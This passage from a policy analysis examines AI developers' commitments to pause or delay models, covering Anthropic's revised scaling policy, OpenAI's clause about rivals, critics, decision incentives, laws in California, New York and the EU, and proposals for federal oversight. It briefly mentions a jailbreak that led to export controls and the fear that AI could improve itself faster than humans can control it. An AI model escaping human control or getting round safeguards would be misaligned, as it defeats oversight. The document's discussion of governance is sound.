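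Nobody has measured that effect. It is probably small for a pause of a few weeks but could be large for one of several years. The argument is therefore much stronger against a promise to stop indefinitely than against a promise to delay a launch until a particular safeguard works.

Every developer can use the same argument. Suppose five companies each add 1 point of risk, and a pause by any one of them would raise the other four's combined risk by 1.2 points. Each company is right that pausing alone would increase the total risk by 0.2 points. But if all five paused, the risk would fall from 5 points to zero. The argument supports a rule that binds everyone. Anthropic accepts this, and says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

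GovAI agrees that the collective-action problem is real but thinks Anthropic could still have promised more on its own. For example, Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required board approval to deploy models above a certain level of ability, without falling far behind a rival.

Amodei still thinks stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He gives no test for deciding whether it can, so it would be hard to hold the company to that statement.

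### Commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic's policy has always had some exception for competition. In 2023, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was broader, and Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

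According to GovAI, Anthropic's policy used to start from strong protections, which the company could weaken if rivals were careless. Version 3 starts from weaker protections, which Anthropic promises to strengthen if it has a clear lead or if rivals are careful.

Anthropic also makes a weaker promise. If a rival has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

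Anthropic promises to delay models that cross its research threshold only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful, and both conditions will be hard to meet. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a large lead. The second condition requires all of its rivals to be careful. If Anthropic had four such rivals and was 80% sure about each independently, it could be only 41% sure about all four. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a condition applies and will have to use its judgment.

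OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has a clause about rivals. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only after it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must also announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI must therefore keep its safeguards in place if it is unsure what a rival has done, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay if it is unsure.

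OpenAI's clause is therefore stricter as written, although OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions. Judging risk relative to competitors also creates a problem for both companies. If two companies are each about to release a hazardous model, each can correctly say that its release adds little risk because the other's is coming anyway. Both models then reach the public, even if neither company would have released its model first.

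### The critics

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects statements by employees who had described the policy as a real commitment to pause, including one who had insisted that the conditions for pausing were very clear. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, but he argues that it benefited from the stronger impression its staff gave. In his view, from now on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent."

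He doesn't think Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would, and he gives the company credit for announcing the change before it needed to break the rule. He mainly worries that a company can almost always find a less careful rival to use as an excuse. He also expects the change to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. The delays it announced in November 2026 are some evidence that he was wrong, since no rule required them. But six weeks is a short pause. Two days after the announcement, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called Anthropic's standard of safety "still woefully inadequate".

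In the same month, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports the statement's main charge, that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. The statement is better evidence of lost trust than of a mistake in Anthropic's reasoning.

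GovAI first reacted negatively but came to a milder conclusion. It considers three options. Anthropic could have kept its commitment and paused when necessary, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception for rivals, which would have tempted it to argue that its own added risk was small even when it wasn't. The third option, which Anthropic chose, was to drop the commitment, explain why and publish more about its risks. GovAI prefers this option, partly because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

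Even so, GovAI sees a real loss, because a pause by a leading company would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies a release anyway would attract much less attention. GovAI also argued in March that a company that blames competition for its weaker promises should campaign harder for regulation, and Amodei has since done so.

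### What each decider knows and gains

The cutoff will depend on the interests of whoever sets it. Suppose that in the worked case a false alarm causes a loss of F and a miss causes a loss of 20F, but the company's executives would bear only a tenth of the loss from a miss and all of the loss from a false alarm. They would act as if a miss were only twice as bad as a false alarm. Their cutoff would be 1.75 instead of 0.22, and they would catch 40% of hazardous models instead of 90%. Society's expected loss would be 1.24F per model, which is more than the 0.9F it would lose if every model were halted untested.

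A regulator might make the opposite mistake, because the public blames it for disasters but seldom notices the benefits it delays. If it weighed misses ten times too heavily, it would halt 91% of safe models, and the loss would be 0.82F. With these figures, the cautious regulator causes a smaller loss than the self-interested company, but both losses are much larger than the lowest possible loss of 0.57F.

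When several people see the same evidence and any of them can stop a release, the most cautious person sets the cutoff, so their biases don't average out. The least cautious person sets it if they must all agree to a halt.

| Decider | What they know | What they stand to gain or lose | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Full test results, launch plans and some information about rivals | Revenue, their shares and the company's lead | They make the final decision at Anthropic and OpenAI |
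| Internal safety officers | Details of the tests and safeguards, including their weaknesses | Their reputation for safety, but also their jobs | Anthropic's officer must approve each Risk Report along with the chief executive; OpenAI's advisory group only recommends |
| Boards and trusts | Mostly what the company's staff tell them | A board answers for the company's success; Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in it | At Anthropic, both must approve a report that relies heavily on rivals' risks; a board committee oversees OpenAI's decisions |
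| Outside evaluators | Whatever access the company allows, plus experience with other developers | Their credibility, and often future access or contracts | None, but they can publish criticism |
| Regulators | More about attackers and national security, less about the model | Blame for disasters and for blocking useful products | Depends on the law |

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose any changes to the policy. The board has to approve the changes after consulting the trust. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two officials, and the chief executive runs the company that employs the officer.

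Anthropic has some protections against a bad decision by its leaders. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report violations anonymously. Any such report about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company has followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

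Outside review of the risk itself is more limited. It is required only if the trust requests it, or if a report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits important information. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, but they receive the report after the executives have approved it and have 30 days to comment, so a review could arrive too late to affect a launch. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and trust consider the report.

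Evaluators who work inside the company could raise concerns sooner. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models. Their position is similar to that of the committees that monitor drug trials, but a drug company that ignored its committee would have to explain itself to a regulator that can refuse approval.

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, want outsiders to help choose the thresholds as well as check them. They point out that food and drug companies aren't the only judges of their own products' safety. They found it "chilling" that in 2025 Google alone decided where to set its warning line for cyberattacks, whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed it and what to do next. They don't regard industry bodies as independent either, because nearly all of those bodies' funding comes from leading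 developers.

The case for outside involvement is strongest when judging how bad a missed danger would be, since the public would suffer most of the harm and a company has no special knowledge of how much risk people will accept. Companies know much more about how their tests work. A public body could sensibly set the tolerable risk, while the company and outside testers work out which test score corresponds to it.

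### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main laws require developers to set their own cutoffs. No law in force sets a test score or probability of harm at which a developer must halt a model.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required any developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. These figures define which risks a company must consider but don't set a limit on how much risk it may take.

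A developer can lower its own threshold without breaking this law, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may also be exempt from the duties that apply to each new frontier model. According to Kaplan, these include most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have set a legal cutoff, though a vague one, by banning the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments replaced that ban with duties close to California's.

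The European Union's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to a rule for halting a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused. For each serious risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers, usually based on a model's capabilities, and justify the level of risk it would accept. The company may develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable by those criteria.

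Signatories must also leave a *safety margin* to allow for improvements in the model after testing, weak elicitation and safeguards that attackers might get around. In the earlier example, where danger began at 70 points and the alert threshold was 53, the margin was 17 points. The code doesn't specify a number for how wide the margin should be.

| Law or code | Who sets the cutoff | When a developer must halt | Enforcement |
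|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The developer | When its own framework requires it | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | The developer | When its own framework requires it | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Code of practice (EU) | The developer, with a justification and a safety margin | When it finds the risk unacceptable by its own criteria | Under the AI Act, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the European Commission can also restrict or recall a model |

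European regulators have been able to use these powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. They could challenge a company's criteria as too lax, so a company that signed the code has less freedom to weaken its cutoff in Europe than in California. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't automatically change what regulators can hold it to.

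### Should a government agency decide?

Amodei supported the California and New York laws, but in June 2026 he argued that transparency was no longer enough. He proposed a system modelled on aviation, in which frontier models would have to pass technical testing. For models with unacceptable risks, the Miami Herald quotes him as saying, "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment."

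Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that protections can keep up. Johnson reports that in November Amodei suggested Congress could give a federal centre the power to decide when a pause is warranted. Under the plan, as Parekh (2026) describes it in the newsletter post *AI*, government agencies or private testers they license would examine frontier models. The government could block a training run as well as a release if a model crossed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train.

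Amodei also considered a limit on the computing power companies use for research. He prefers thresholds because a developer can get permission to continue by making its model safer, whereas a compute limit slows careful and careless developers alike.

A rule that binds every American developer would solve much of the problem Anthropic complains about, since pausing would no longer give the lead to a domestic rival. Such a rule wouldn't bind developers in China, but Amodei says the United States can restrict exports of advanced chips and pursue a safety agreement with China.

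Some critics distrust the proposal because of who made it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown could help whichever company is ahead. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the thresholds, but it isn't an argument against having an agency enforce them.

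Anthropic wants the option of a pause partly because it fears that AI systems will start improving themselves faster than people can control. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) cites the group's own research against the idea that such self-improvement would produce an all-powerful system. If the group is right, halts based on that fear would mostly be false alarms, but its objection wouldn't affect thresholds for hacking or biological weapons.

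The most serious objection is that a government might misuse the power. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says that a well-run system based on risk assessments would be ideal, but that it would be less able to withstand a malicious or incompetent government because those assessments are subjective. It sets out rules for how companies allocate their computing power as another way to slow development. An official would find it harder to manipulate a count of chips than a judgment about danger, although compute is a poorer measure of danger. Companies face the same choice between exact and meaningful cutoffs in their own policies.

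In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without clear rules for when to halt a deployment, and the company shut off access to both. According to Masnick of the blog Techdirt, a jailbreak triggered the controls, and Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted the government.

The jailbreak was an evaluation finding, possibly a serious one, but the public had no federal cutoff to compare it with. *Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation* (Shivaram, 2026) reported confusion over whether the administration had the legal authority to suspend AI technology. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) took the episode as further evidence that the country needs a more stable system. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble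 and McSherry, 2026) called the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and argued that the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic were unconstitutional.

The episode can support either side. It shows that officials may use such a power suddenly and without explanation, but also that they can already stop a model, so refusing to pass a law wouldn't prevent them from doing so. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. For that to work, the agency would have to publish its cutoff in advance, give reasons for each halt and let developers appeal to a court. These requirements would constrain the agency as a fixed cutoff constrains a company.

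An agency also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which a federal centre would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. The centre couldn't block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. If, for example, it could finish only 9 of 12 evaluations a year on time, the other three models could be released without a completed evaluation, and they would probably be the hardest to assess. The institute suggests that, with only about five leading developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

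An agency's approval also wouldn't settle who pays if the agency makes a mistake. Amodei wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the law. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules than Congress in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Liability gives a company a reason to halt a model that an overworked agency has approved, but that incentive is limited by how much the company could pay, which might be far less than the harm from a catastrophe.

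Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. The bill would still need the president's signature.
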